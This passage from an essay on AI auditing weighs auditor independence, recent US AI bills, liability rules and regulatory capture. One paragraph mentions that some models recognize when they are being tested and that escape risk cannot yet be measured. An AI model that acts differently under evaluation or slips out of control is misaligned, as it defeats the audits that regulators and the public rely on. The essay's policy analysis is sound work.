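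The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the central fund. But incompetence can't easily explain the old results, since honest mistakes would not have clustered just below the limit. The auditors were in the same position as the New York garages that passed polluting cars to keep their customers.

Most plans for auditing AI resemble Gujarat's old system. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Since the companies are policing themselves, they presumably choose and pay their own auditors. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's report can drop out. Illinois's SB 315 likewise appears to leave developers to hire their own auditors.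 A legal duty to have an audit is harder to escape than a promise, but it doesn't by itself remove the auditor's fear of losing the client.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to control who may audit or certify AI systems. AB 1405 would have auditors enroll with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct. Auditors who could lose their registration would have a reason to resist pressure from clients, though clients would still pay them. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries. If several bodies offered certificates, the most lenient could attract the most developers, and the defense would also weaken liability.

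None of these plans combines random assignment with a central fund, as Gujarat did. A government could do so fairly easily by charging every frontier developer a fee and having a public agency assign the auditors. There may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random, but the agency could still choose which auditor each developer gets. It would also need the power to make developers give auditors access to their models, because even an auditor who takes no money from a company depends on it for that access.

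Gujarat's auditors could take a measurement and compare it with a legal limit. AI auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape control, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. An honest auditor might therefore certify a dangerous model. In Gan's race model, better safety work without a limit on speed also does little to slow the race.

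### What the rules would cost

Defenders of markets reply that rules also do harm by delaying useful products, as Peltzman argued about the drug law of 1962. Approval rules could similarly delay an AI system capable of finding new medicines. Liability partly answers this objection, because a company can release a product without prior approval and pay only if the product does harm.

But liability can keep useful products off the market. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. Suppose an AI model is worth $100 to society, earns its developer $2 and does $5 of harm to strangers. Society gains $95 from it, but a strictly liable developer would lose $3 and withdraw it. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule largely for this reason, since it lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who don't pay for the model. Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability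 and subsidize the benefits instead. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from removing a particular ability that might get it sued, such as finding flaws in computer code, even if most people used that ability to fix the flaws.

Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. An audit that costs $10 million is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can exempt small developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic harm as long as only rich companies can train the most dangerous models.

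The objection that regulated companies may take over the regulator is harder to answer. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call capture. Toy safety is a good example. After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint, Congress passed a law the next year that required toymakers to have independent laboratories test children's products. Mattel then got permission to use its own laboratories, while small workshops that had never sold a leaded toy had to pay outside ones.

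AI companies have more money and expertise than toymakers, and a new agency would have to hire many of its staff from those AI companies. Developers could capture a mutual insurer even more easily because they would own it. Trout's plan would also give insurance companies a reason to lobby for requirements that are profitable but don't make anyone safer. Courts are harder to capture because a different judge and jury hear each case, but an industry can still ask the legislature to limit damages, as the nuclear industry did in 1957.

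Regulatory capture is a good reason to keep rules simple and publish inspection results. It is a weaker reason to leave auditing to developers, because an auditor that a developer hires, pays and can dismiss depends on that developer from the start.
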